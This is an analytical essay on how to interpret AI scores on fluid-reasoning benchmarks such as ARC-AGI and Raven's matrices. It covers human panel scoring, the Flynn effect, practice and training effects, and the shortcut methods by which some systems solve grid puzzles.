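Comparing a system with a panel's best results tests whether it can do everything that somebody in the group can do. The result depends on the size of the panel, because each extra person may solve a task that the others could not. Groups of machines benefit in the same way. In the 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%. Comparing one model with a human panel is like comparing that best entry with all the entries combined. A fairer comparison would use a panel of ten models and count the tasks that at least two of them solved.

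Average human scores come closer to what most readers imagine when they see "human" on a chart, but they describe particular people in particular conditions. LeGris and colleagues write that their average shows how a paid Mechanical Turk worker "will typically do at the given pay rate", and they warn that different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample might change it.

Comparing a system with a trained expert makes less sense for fluid reasoning than for medicine or chess, because a person who has practised hundreds of ARC puzzles has learned procedures for them and no longer finds them new. The nearest equivalent to an expert is a very able person without practice. Chollet and colleagues say that highly intelligent people could get more than 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks right "without much effort". A system that scores 97% or 98% may therefore be level with such people or far behind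 them, because the test has almost no harder tasks that would show the difference.

A system's rank in the human distribution is the share of people it outscores. Calculating it requires knowing how widely people's scores spread. Suppose people average 60% on a test and their scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a system at 53% outscores about 24% of people, and if it is 20 points, about 36%. The ARC-AGI-2 study could support only a rough ranking because each participant tried about 33 test grids on average, and different people got different ones. With so few grids, chance alone would typically move a person's score by eight or nine points.

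A rank would also avoid some of the problems with ratios, since it doesn't require equal steps of ability or a true zero. But it would still only describe how someone did on these puzzles compared with these people.

### Choosing tasks that people can solve

ARC Prize excluded candidate tasks from ARC-AGI-2 as "too challenging" if fewer than two people solved them. In ARC-AGI-3 it sent such games back to their developers for changes. Because ARC Prize removed or sent back every task that would have lowered the panel score, the score on the finished test has to be 100%. momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the testers adjusted the analysis until it gave the result they wanted. The rule does guarantee the score, but the charge seems too harsh because ARC Prize states the rule openly.

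Passing the threshold doesn't mean that a task is easy for people. If one person in five can solve a task, the chance that at least two of ten random testers solve it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%.

Even a task that only one person in ten can solve has about a 26% chance of being included in the test, because a group of ten may happen to contain at least two people who can solve it. A new panel might therefore score below 100% on the same test. If one person in five can solve a task, for example, a second group of ten would have only a 62% chance of containing at least two people who can.

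A newer benchmark, *ARCANA* (2026), instead kept the eight of its 200 tasks that fewer than two people solved. At least two people solved each of the other 192, for a panel score of 96% if minor typing errors are forgiven, while the average person solved about 69% of the tasks. One of the eight was based on Kepler's second law, and only one of six participants solved it. That person already knew the law, so the others' failure may have had more to do with not having learned the physics than with their reasoning. Dropping the eight tasks would have raised the panel score to 100% but the average only to 71% or 72%, assuming six people tried each task.

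Dropping tasks can also change the machine's score. LeGris and colleagues compared their crowd-workers with a system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the 400 public evaluation tasks with two attempts each. Only people solved 225 of the tasks, only the system solved two, and neither solved seven. Removing the nine tasks that no person solved would have raised the system's score slightly, from 42.0% to 42.5%. The effect could be different for today's much stronger systems. If a system can solve many puzzles that stump nearly everyone, its score on a test without those puzzles won't reflect that ability.

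The Foundation also removed from ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved, because brute-force search could solve those tasks. This makes sense for a test meant to find what people can do and machines can't, but the gap between people and machines on the test is therefore not an estimate of their gap on grid puzzles in general.

### Pay, time limits and effort

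The way the Foundation paid people may have lowered their scores. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study earned $5 per solved task and had 90 minutes. Suppose someone is stuck on a task and thinks ten more minutes would give them a 40% chance of solving it, worth $2 on average. The median solved test grid took 2.2 minutes, so they could probably earn $15 or more in that time by solving several easier tasks. If they move on, the study records a failure. It counts any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a task and skipped it can get the same result as someone who worked on it and got it wrong.

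The ARC-AGI-3 study shows signs of this behaviour. Players could spend 20 minutes on a game before staff prompted them to finish, but the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most failures seem to come from people giving up rather than running out of time. The Foundation noticed that some participants rushed through games and abandoned the hard ones. It excluded their sessions because it thought they had misunderstood the incentives, though they may have understood them well. Excluding these sessions probably raised the human results, which works against the effect of the pay.

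Paying people for each solve may not lower scores overall, because the money also gives them a reason to try. The crowd-workers had no time limit per task and almost no financial reason to get the answer right. They took an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation tasks, including the time to draw the grid. That is far longer than the 30 seconds the Foundation gives as the human average for ARC-AGI-1, so whether people solve these puzzles quickly depends on which people and which tasks are measured.

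### What the panel score is for

ARC Prize defends the panel score as evidence that ordinary people can solve the tasks. Its core claim for ARC-AGI-3 is that at least two people from a "small uncontrolled panel of around ten members of the general public" completed each game. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that people can solve all the tasks without prior training.

This defence is reasonable because a benchmark can contain broken puzzles, with a wrong answer key or a rule that nobody could infer, and we would learn nothing about a model from its failure on those. Two people are very unlikely to draw the same complete grid by luck, so their success is good evidence that the examples lead to the intended answer. It doesn't rule out other reasonable answers, and the launch announcement says that some tasks are ambiguous enough to need two guesses.

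LeGris and colleagues offer another argument for this kind of figure by distinguishing performance, how well people do in given conditions, from competence, whether people can in principle solve the task. Bored or badly paid participants lower the average, but a single success proves that a person can solve the task. As evidence of human competence, two solvers among ten ordinary people are more convincing than two among AI researchers.

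The panel score shows whether untrained people can solve each of these tasks. Estimating how much of the test a typical person would solve requires an average, and estimating how many people a system beats requires the spread of individual scores. Publishing even just the average next to the panel score would help, as ARC Prize did in its 2025 launch table and *ARCANA* does with its 96% and 69%.

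## Can test scores rise without fluid reasoning rising?

People's test scores can rise without their fluid reasoning rising, at least to some extent. Someone who takes the same intelligence test twice usually does better the second time. Average scores on tests of fluid reasoning also rose so much during the twentieth century that psychologists disagree about how much of the rise reflects better reasoning. AI developers can produce a similar gain by training a model on a large number of puzzles like the ones in the test. Judging any of these gains requires knowing why psychologists trust tests of fluid reasoning.

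### What supports Raven's as a test of fluid reasoning

John Raven and Lionel Penrose developed the first Raven's Progressive Matrices in the 1930s. The Advanced version, meant for able adults, has 12 practice problems and 36 main ones, and test-takers get 40 minutes for the main set. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing and eight options for filling it.

*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) gives an example that resembles one of the easiest problems. Every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square. Each shape has lines through it, which are dark in one drawing per row, striped in another and clear in the third. The lines point the same way within a row but change direction from row to row. The third row already has a triangle and a diamond, neither with dark lines, and its lines slant, so the missing drawing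 must be a square with dark, slanting lines.

Raven's appears to test reasoning, but psychologists can't check it against a perfect measure of fluid reasoning because there isn't one. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed using a theory about an ability to predict which other measures a test should agree with and which it shouldn't. The test gains support as these predictions come true. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predicted relations a nomological network.

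Cronbach and Meehl invent an example in which a test's scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, scores should correlate with other students' ratings of how tense someone is and with an established anxiety scale, and they do, at .45 and .68. Scores hardly correlate with vocational aims, though they should if the test measures ambition, so anxiety remains the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl add that when two tests of the same thing don't agree as predicted, the correlation alone can't show whether the fault lies with one test, the other test or the theory.

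Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022), in *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, report many of the correlations between Raven's and other tests. They combined 142 studies of the Advanced version, with 26,848 participants. Under roughly the standard time limit, scores correlated at about .49 with other tests of fluid reasoning and about .30 with tests of verbal ability. The theory predicts this difference, but scores also correlated at .52 with tests of spatial visualisation, such as working out how a folded sheet of paper will look. These correlations alone give as much reason to call Raven's a spatial test as a test of fluid reasoning.

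Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of the differences in one that go with differences in the other. Raven's therefore shares only about 24% of its variance with other tests of fluid reasoning. Measurement error explains part of the shortfall. Tatel and colleagues estimate that people's scores on the full test would correlate at about .87 with their scores on a later occasion, which would leave about 13% for chance and passing influences. The other tests have errors of their own. Even so, Tatel and colleagues reject the claim that Raven's measures general intelligence "and little else", and they cite Gignac (2015) among the researchers who think it also draws on several other abilities.

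The mix of abilities behind a score also depends on the time limit. When testers allowed less than a minute per problem, the correlation between test scores and scores on speed tests that strain memory rose from .27 to .46. The problems were the same, but people seem to have solved them partly with different abilities.

Carpenter and colleagues studied how people solve Raven's by tracking the eye movements of 12 students who thought aloud during the test. All the students worked in small steps, comparing neighbouring drawings and finding one rule at a time. Better solvers found more abstract rules and kept track of more goals at once. Across two experiments, students got about 16% of problems wrong when there was one rule to find, and about 59% when there were three or four.

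Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs to test this account. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 problems, which matched the median student. BETTERAVEN had better control of its goals, could backtrack after a wrong guess, and could find a more abstract type of rule. It solved 32, as many as the best student.

In a separate experiment, 45 students learned a fixed strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs. The strategy left them no pattern to discover, but they had to remember a growing stack of subgoals. Their errors still correlated at .77 with their errors on Raven's. This is good evidence that Raven's draws on the ability to manage goals, which people need for many kinds of complicated reasoning.

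The account has weak points too. FAIRAVEN solved all the easier problems and failed 90% of the harder ones, whereas students with similar total scores failed 17% of the easier problems and 70% of the harder ones. Unsworth and Engle (2005) also discuss studies suggesting that differences in item difficulty contribute little to the link between Raven's and working memory. If keeping track of several rules were the main reason for that link, it should be stronger on the harder problems.

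Carpenter and colleagues found that only five types of rule governed almost all the Raven's problems they examined, and they built such rules into their programs. A person who learned the five types in advance could skip much of the work of discovering them, so their score would probably rise even if they were no better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

### Higher scores in later generations

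Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. As a result, people who take an older version of a test almost always average above 100. British children gained 14 IQ points on Raven's between 1942 and 2008. Dutch military conscripts gained 21 points on a similar test between 1952 and 1982. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the average conscript of 1982 would have outscored about 92% of those from 1952.

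Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) pooled studies of nearly four million people and found average gains of 0.41 IQ points a year on fluid tests and 0.21 on crystallized ones. These gains fit poorly with Cattell's idea that fluid reasoning depends very little on prior learning. One would also expect better schooling to raise crystallized scores more, since schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic but not matrix puzzles.

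The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that Americans of 1932 would have had an average IQ of 80 by the standards of 1997, and that nearly a quarter of them would have appeared "deficient". It is more plausible that many of them had little experience with problems of this kind than that they reasoned so poorly. Familiarity with a test can change people's scores even when their reasoning ability is the same.

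Flynn argued in 1987 that the tests measure only a minor kind of abstract problem-solving. He reasoned that if intelligence itself had risen so much, there should have been a cultural renaissance, and nobody had seen one. He later gave up this view. Researchers who think part of the rise is real can point to schooling, since each extra year seems to raise IQ by one to five points, and to better nutrition, since people grew taller over the same period. But nutrition doesn't explain the Dutch gains well. The conscripts of 1962 were in the womb or newly born during the famine of 1944, and their scores show no dip.

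Researchers can investigate the dispute by checking for measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever generation they belong to. A simple model splits the average gain on each part of a test in two:

gain on part *j* = *λⱼ* · Δ*θ* + Δ*τⱼ*

Here Δ*θ* is the rise in the underlying ability and *λⱼ* is how strongly that part of the test depends on it. The last term, Δ*τⱼ*, is the rise that would occur even if ability stayed the same, for example because the format has become familiar. Invariance requires that, for every part, Δ*τⱼ* is zero and *λⱼ* is the same in both generations.

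Suppose a test has three parts, which gain 8, 6 and 4 points for each unit of ability. If ability rises by half a unit and nothing else changes, the parts gain 4, 3 and 2 points. If they instead gain 10, 3 and 2, ability alone can't explain the pattern. The simplest explanation is that ability rose by half a unit and that 6 of the 10 points on the first part have some other cause. The total score alone wouldn't show this, because a gain of 15 points could come from any combination of higher ability and other causes.

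*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) investigated whether five intelligence tests were measurement invariant, which would mean that score gains reflect gains in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. Research of this kind has found that changes in those abilities don't fully account for the rise in scores known as the Flynn effect, though the abilities could still have risen.

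Some gains do pass the check. Four representative samples of German speakers, 1,223 people in all, took a version of Raven's in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024, and the data met the condition of invariance. Scores stagnated until 2011 and then rose, at a rate of 11 IQ points per decade between some samples. Invariance suggests that this gain came through whatever ability the problems have in common, which might be fluid reasoning or skill with matrices. We can't tell which from Raven's alone, because all its problems are matrices.

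### Higher scores on a second attempt

Children who take the same IQ test again usually gain five or six points. Greater familiarity with tests is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 21-point rise among Dutch conscripts, but it could plausibly cause smaller gains.

People can also improve within a single sitting. Tatel and colleagues conclude that both the practice problems and the early main problems of Raven's seem to help with the later ones. But they also report that Bors and Stokes (1998), who designed a 12-problem version, found no significant difference between people who had first done the whole practice set and people who had seen only two of its problems.

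A test can be very reliable and still have a practice effect. According to Tatel and colleagues, Bors and Vigneau (2003) gave the Advanced version to 67 adults aged 26 to 79 and repeated it 45 days later. The two sets of scores correlated at .85, so people largely kept their order. The correlation doesn't measure whether scores rose, because it would have been 1 even if everyone had gained exactly five points.

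Hayes and colleagues (2015) traced much of the gain on a repeated Raven's test to better strategy, which they inferred from people's eye movements. Work by Carpenter and colleagues suggests what a better strategy might be. In one difficult problem, most people would first group rectangles with rectangles and curves with curves. That doesn't work, and the solver has to group the shapes by direction instead. Someone who has discovered this can try it right away on the next problem where the obvious grouping fails.

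A defender of the higher score can reply that finding a better strategy is itself fluid reasoning. Carpenter and colleagues quote Marshalek, Lohman and Snow, who studied 241 high school students and found that Raven's and other complex reasoning tests were at the centre of the relations among ability tests. Marshalek and colleagues suggest that complex tasks require people to assemble a strategy, monitor it and adapt it. This is a good reply for the sitting in which someone works out the strategy, but by the second sitting they have already learned it, so using it is closer to crystallized intelligence.

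The second score might also be more accurate. Tatel and colleagues suggest that practice may bring people to a common level of skill with the format, so that the remaining differences depend more on general ability. That could well be true when everyone has had the same practice, but it wouldn't justify comparing the scores of someone who has seen a dozen matrices and someone who has worked through thousands.

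### Training on puzzles like the ones in the test

AI developers can give a model far more practice than any person could get. Because the ARC Prize Foundation keeps its scoring tasks private, a model can't succeed by memorising published answers. But a developer doesn't need to see the private tasks to prepare a model for them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it is enough to have public tasks that closely resemble the private ones and a reliable way to check solutions. The developer can then run a loop:

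1. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A checking program keeps the correct solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to them, then starts again with the improved model.

The model might turn the earlier rule, "keep only the largest structure", into "keep the smallest", "keep the one with the most holes" and "keep the largest and turn it blue". The Foundation thinks such a loop could reach millions of tasks, enough to cover the area densely. A model trained this way would have little or nothing left to work out during the test.

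A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose every puzzle applies two operations in sequence from a library of 200. There are 200 × 200 = 40,000 possible rules, so a model trained on a million random tasks would practise each rule about 25 times. The grid in a private puzzle would be new to the model, but the rule would be familiar. Longer chains would require more training tasks. With three operations, there would be eight million rules, and a million tasks would cover only about 12% of them. People design the real ARC tasks without a fixed library, so no developer could be sure of covering every rule.

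In Chollet's terms, the training adds to what the model brings to the test, so solving the puzzle is weaker evidence of intelligence. In the invariance model, the same training can increase the term for gains that don't come from ability.

Competitors already train openly on generated tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won that year's contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, ahead of 17% for the runner-up. The team relied heavily on generated data, but its system also adjusted itself to each puzzle's examples before answering, so we can't tell from its score how much the generated tasks contributed. The result does suggest that training on generated tasks doesn't guarantee a high score, at least for a four-billion-parameter model. On the easier test, practice on the format can raise a system's score a lot, as Cognizant's small model shows.

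### Gemini 3 and ARC's colours

The Foundation believes that leading models have already benefited from this kind of training, on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation gives models each puzzle as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. It doesn't mention ARC or tell the models which digit stands for which colour. Yet the model's written reasoning on one puzzle included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC uses for those digits.

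Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the model had picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers. It could also have solved the puzzle using the numbers alone, without mentioning colours. The Foundation's conclusion that ARC data are well represented in the model seems right.

But a model could have learned the colours in several ways. ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, and people have written programs and articles that use the same colour code, so a model could pick it up from these without any special training. Its developer might also have trained it on the public tasks, which the Foundation publishes partly so that test-takers can learn the format, or on millions of generated puzzles. Only training on the generated puzzles would mean that the private tasks held little that was new to the model. The excerpt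 fits all three explanations, so it is much better evidence that the model knew the format than that it had practised most of the rules.

The excerpt also comes from one model, whereas the claim is about leading models in general. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the Foundation acknowledges that it can't determine whether what it calls overfitting is accidental or intentional, or precisely quantify how much it helps. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats the excerpt three months later without adding an estimate. On this evidence, such training could account for anywhere from almost none to most of an 85% score.

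Even a large effect wouldn't prove that the model had gained no reasoning ability. Practice on millions of varied puzzles might teach it general habits, such as testing a rule against every example before accepting it. The Foundation describes the newer reasoning models as genuine progress and says they can adapt to tasks some distance from what they know. It also says that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way. That contrast may be too sharp, because the Flynn effect suggests that people's performance on abstract puzzles also depends on what their upbringing has made familiar.

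A developer could measure the effect of practice by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one also practised on generated ARC puzzles. The difference between their scores on the private tasks would show how much the practice raised the score. Lower scores on newer tests are weaker evidence, since those tests may also be harder.

The developer could then give both copies number series and other reasoning problems that look nothing like coloured grids. If the practised copy did better only on ARC, the gain would probably be specific to the puzzles, like that of a person who has learned the five types of rule in Raven's. If it also did better on the other reasoning problems, but not on a vocabulary test, that would be good evidence that its reasoning had improved.

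## Can a system score well without reasoning as people do?

A system can score well on a reasoning test without reasoning as people do. Researchers have built programs that reach respectable scores on abstract puzzles by methods no person would use, and some of those methods work only on those puzzles. This matters for inferring an ability from a score, because a correct answer is evidence of the ability only if a solver without it would probably have got the answer wrong.

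The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(correct answer | solver has the ability) / P(correct answer | solver lacks the ability)

Suppose solvers who can reason get 90% of a set of puzzles right, and everyone else gets 5% right by guessing. One correct answer then multiplies the odds that the solver can reason by 18. If a shortcut lets the others get 80% right, a correct answer multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence. A longer test exposes guessing, but it may not expose a shortcut. A shortcut that works on one puzzle tends to work on the next for the same reason, so a hundred correct answers may be hardly better evidence of reasoning than one.

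### Answers hidden in the options

RAVEN is a dataset of computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, with eight options per puzzle. In 2021 Hu and colleagues showed that neural networks could solve many of the puzzles from the options alone. The program that generated the puzzles had made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right one, so comparing the options could reveal the answer.

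Suppose the right answer is a large black square. The seven wrong options might be a small and a medium black square, a large grey and a large white square, and a large black circle, triangle and hexagon. Six of the eight options are large, six are black and five are squares. A network that picks the option with the most common size, colour and shape gets the puzzle right without any information about the rule.

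Researchers have since repaired the flaw in versions called I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR. One fix is to offer every combination of two sizes, two colours and two shapes. Each feature then appears in exactly four options, so counting features doesn't help. Testers can also check for the flaw by hiding the matrix. If accuracy stays above chance, which is one in eight, the options alone contain clues to the answer. The ARC tests avoid this particular shortcut because the solver has to draw the answer.

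### A search through hand-written operations

The entry that won the 2020 ARC contest with 20% was a brute-force search. Programs of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. People write a library of grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring, recolouring or letting objects drop.
2. The program chains these operations together in every possible order, up to some length.
3. It runs each chain on the example inputs and keeps the chains that reproduce every example output.
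4. It applies a surviving chain to the new input.

With 100 operations, there are a million possible chains of three and ten billion of five, so the method soon runs out of time on longer rules. It can still do well on short rules. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) lists a 2024 rule search that reached 40% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks without training on any data.

In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple tasks based on 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of the tasks, the first-place program from ARC's Kaggle contest solved 52%, and GPT-4 solved 25%. If the scores are read as shares of human fluid reasoning, the program had 57% of it and GPT-4 had 27%. But GPT-4 could attempt a number series or Horn's shoe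 puzzle, while the program, which searches grid operations, could attempt neither.

Part of the search resembles reasoning, since a careful person also drops a rule like "keep the red shape" when the second example contradicts it. The main difference is that a person has to think of the candidate rules, whereas the program builds them from parts that people wrote specifically for ARC. The program therefore starts with much of the solution, as does a model that has practised on generated puzzles.

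### Small networks that only solve grid puzzles

Systems can also do fairly well without a library of operations. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a neural network with 7 million parameters, won the top paper award in the 2025 ARC contest. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports in *Less is More* that TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2's, with two tries per puzzle. DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025 with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%.

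TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It revises the notes six times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle many times. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on puzzles from ARC and ConceptARC, with 1,000 altered versions of each example that shuffled the colours or rotated, flipped or shifted the grids. In training, TRM learns a separate code for each version of each puzzle. Its final answer is the most common one across the versions. Because it needs a learned code for every puzzle, it can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

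CompressARC, a network built by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 parameters. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving and starts again from random settings for each new puzzle. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and about 35% of its training tasks, taking around 20 minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

The idea behind CompressARC is that the shortest description of a puzzle will probably contain its rule. The network has to reproduce all the grids in the puzzle, except that it may fill in the missing answer however it likes. Training minimises

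*L* = KL( N(*μ*, *Σ*) ‖ N(0, *I*) ) + cross-entropy

The KL term measures how much information the network's input contains about the puzzle, by comparing that input with pure noise. The cross-entropy measures how badly the network reproduces the known grids. Memorising every grid separately would take a lot of information. Storing what the grids have in common and using it for all of them takes less information, and also fills in the missing grid.

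In one puzzle that Liao and Gu analyse, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 training steps, the network copied the lines. After 350 steps, it gave the side boxes the right colours, but it still coloured over the lines and had not settled on a colour for the middle box. Only four of the 18 arrays in its input still contained information. These held, among other things, the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. A person would probably explain the puzzle in similar terms.

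So CompressARC may have found something close to the intended rule, but its designers gave it a lot of help. They built it to treat all colours alike, and all rotations and reflections of a grid alike, and added special operations for moving information across the grid. An ordinary image network trained only on each puzzle's own examples solved 0.75% of the puzzles. Liao and Gu see their method as a possible alternative route to AGI. AGI seems a long way from a network with so much structure designed for coloured grids, though its results do suggest that some ARC puzzles require very little training data.

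A "share of human fluid reasoning" is hard to interpret for a system that only solves these tasks. The crowd-workers in LeGris and colleagues' study solved, on average, 60.2% of the same public evaluation tasks within two tries. Dividing TRM's 44.6% by this figure would credit TRM with 74% of the average worker's fluid reasoning, although it can't read a question or continue a series of numbers.

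One could argue that TRM has only the part of fluid reasoning that deals with coloured grids. Its share of the whole would then depend on how large that part is, which the 44.6% score doesn't measure. One could also credit the design rather than the trained network. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained other networks with the same design, and they solved 74.7% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus and 85.3% of a set of large mazes. This is some evidence that the design is good for learning puzzles in general. But the general ability would then belong to the design, and the network tested on ARC still can't solve Sudokus.

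CompressARC learns each puzzle from a handful of examples, so it needs very little of what Chollet calls experience. If we could set aside the knowledge its designers built in, its score of 20% might be better evidence of intelligence, as he defines it, than a much higher score from a model trained on most of the internet.

### Asking for the rule behind the answer

Search programs and tiny networks are easy cases because we know how their designers built them. One way to learn more about a large language model is to ask it for its rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 ConceptARC tasks to three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared the results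 with grids and rules from people who had done the same tasks as images in an earlier study.

They sorted the rules by hand into three kinds. An *intended* rule uses the idea that the task's designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. Four members of the team independently judged 192 of the rules, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

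In one task the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person described the rule in nearly those words. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The designers meant the colour numbers to be arbitrary. Gemini's rule happened to fit the examples, but it produced the wrong answer for the new input.

Claude found a more successful shortcut in a task about overlapping shapes, where the solver had to identify the bottom one. For each colour, it divided the number of cells by the area of the smallest rectangle around them, then chose the colour with the lowest result. This makes sense because a shape that others cover has fewer visible cells. The shortcut would also have worked on the task's other test inputs, but it would probably fail if a solid shape lay underneath one full of holes.

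The table gives the first-attempt results when the models worked from text and could use the programming language Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
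| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure rises to 9% if we leave out rules the researchers couldn't classify.

People are slightly less accurate than o3, but they are ahead when only correct grids with an intended rule count. They gave both on about two thirds of the tasks, assuming that their unclear rules were like their clear ones, while o3 did so on 55%. If none of the unclear rules was the intended one, the human figure would fall to 54%, about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but the missing data make the comparison less certain than it appears from the 27% and 7%.

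On images, accuracy instead understates how often the models find the intended rule. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%, and for Claude 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could state the right rule and still draw the wrong answer. When o3 switched from text to images, its accuracy fell by 46 points, while its rate of intended rules fell by only about 17 points, from 57% to 40%. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from trouble seeing and copying the grids, which someone who looked only at accuracy would mistake for trouble finding the rules.

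A stated rule doesn't prove how a model got its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids followed from their stated rules in more than 90% of cases. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but a model, like a person, could still find an answer one way and then write a different rule that fits it. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers gave each model 48 of the test inputs three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the inputs. The results are therefore better read as how often a model states each kind of rule than as evidence of a fixed strategy for each task.

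### Different from people, but how general?

The main reply to all four cases is that people use shortcuts too, and that a method can differ from ours and still be general. Both points are right. A pocket calculator multiplies in a way no schoolchild does, but it works for any two numbers that fit on its display. A printed table of products up to 12 × 12 also works unlike a person and does equally well on a school test, but it is narrow, because it has no answer for 13 × 13.

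An unintended rule is therefore not a failure in itself, and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. A model that receives digits may reasonably look for numerical patterns. They concede that nobody has tested whether people would do the same if they saw the tasks as digits. But the digits don't fully explain the unintended rules, because when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct grids also came with unintended or incorrect rules. Misread images may account for some of these.

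Beger and colleagues argue that high scores on text don't justify the claim, which some people have made, that models use humanlike abstractions. They add that models which share our concepts would be easier to understand and work with. That is a good reason to want humanlike reasoning, but not to deny that other kinds of reasoning count. Whether a score can be read as a share of human fluid reasoning depends on whether the model's method keeps working where people's reasoning does. If it doesn't, the ratio of the model's score to people's on one set of puzzles won't hold on another.

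One way to find out is to test each rule on more inputs. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test inputs. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the inputs. It solved at least one input in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model's errors had been independent slips, it would have solved all ten inputs in about 1% of the tasks. If it had either applied the right rule perfectly or not known it at all, it would have done so in 63%. It actually did so in 23%, which suggests something in between. The model may often have found a rule that covered only some of the inputs, like Claude's rule for stacks, or found the right rule and applied it unreliably. Asking the model to state its rule as well would help separate these explanations. People should also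 try the same ten inputs, since someone who knows the rule can still make a mistake while drawing ten grids.

Even complete consistency wouldn't prove that a method is general. Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, a network with 18 million parameters, only on their tasks. With three examples per task, it solved 17.6% of the inputs and got all ten right in 2% of the tasks. (TRM solved 7.4% of the inputs, but without the altered versions and the vote that contributed to its ARC score.) With 24 examples per task, VARC solved 77.4% of the inputs and got all ten right in 58% of the tasks, more than any of the language models. So it had learned many of the rules properly, but it needed eight times as many examples and could still do only these puzzles.

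Testers can also change a detail of the puzzles that shouldn't matter. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC's public evaluation tasks with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. A method based only on the shapes and their relations wouldn't depend on which symbols were used, so some of the model's success probably came from familiarity with the digits, perhaps through training on ARC puzzles. But the model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers call the test preliminary, and the new symbols may also be harder for the model to process for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Testing several sets of symbols would help rule this out.

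A sharper test changes the puzzle so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. For Claude's rule, that would mean putting a solid shape at the bottom of the stack and a shape full of holes on top. A model that counts cells would then pick the wrong shape, while one that works out which shape covers which would pick the right one, however it does so. Researchers have applied the same idea to letter-string puzzles.

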